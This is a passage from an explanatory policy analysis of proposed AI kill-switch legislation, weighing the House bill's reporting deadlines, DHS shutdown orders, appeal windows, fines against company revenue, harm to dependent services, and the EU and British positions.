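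Governments already have some power to shut down or restrict AI models. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking capabilities. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. One reason for a new law is therefore to set clearer limits on a power that officials may use anyway.

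A government order is unlikely to be the fastest stop. The House bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The Hugging Face incident lasted less than 12 days, and OpenAI began halting it within six hours of noticing. Once DHS knew, its Secretary would still have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. California's panel wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours, which would help. Even then, a state or federal order would be useful mainly against a company that refused to act or had failed to stop the system.

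Stopping the wrong system also does damage. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points to the risk for businesses that depend on a model. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in the House bill would exempt most makers of such software, but doctors could still be affected, because a prescription tool that runs on a large developer's model would stop working when the model did. The bill requires DHS to consider moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which would limit the damage if the backup was ready.

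A company could challenge a mistaken order, but only after obeying it. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS didn't answer, the request would count as refused. A model could therefore be offline for a week before the company received a decision, and a court challenge could take longer. This is hard on the company, but in an emergency, a stop that waited for an appeal would come too late. A narrow first step, such as suspending one account or slowing the model down, is a better protection against mistakes, and the bill allows both.

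The penalties may not be enough to make the largest companies obey. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from its models makes about $1.4 million a day, so it would lose far less by shutting down. For a company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year, a day of lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce an order, which a company that large might take more seriously than a fine.

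The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*. The main objection, quoted in the title, is that a British switch would not stop an American system. That is correct for a model running in an American data centre, but Britain could still require banks, network operators and data centres on its own territory to be able to cut off a dangerous agent, wherever its developer was based.
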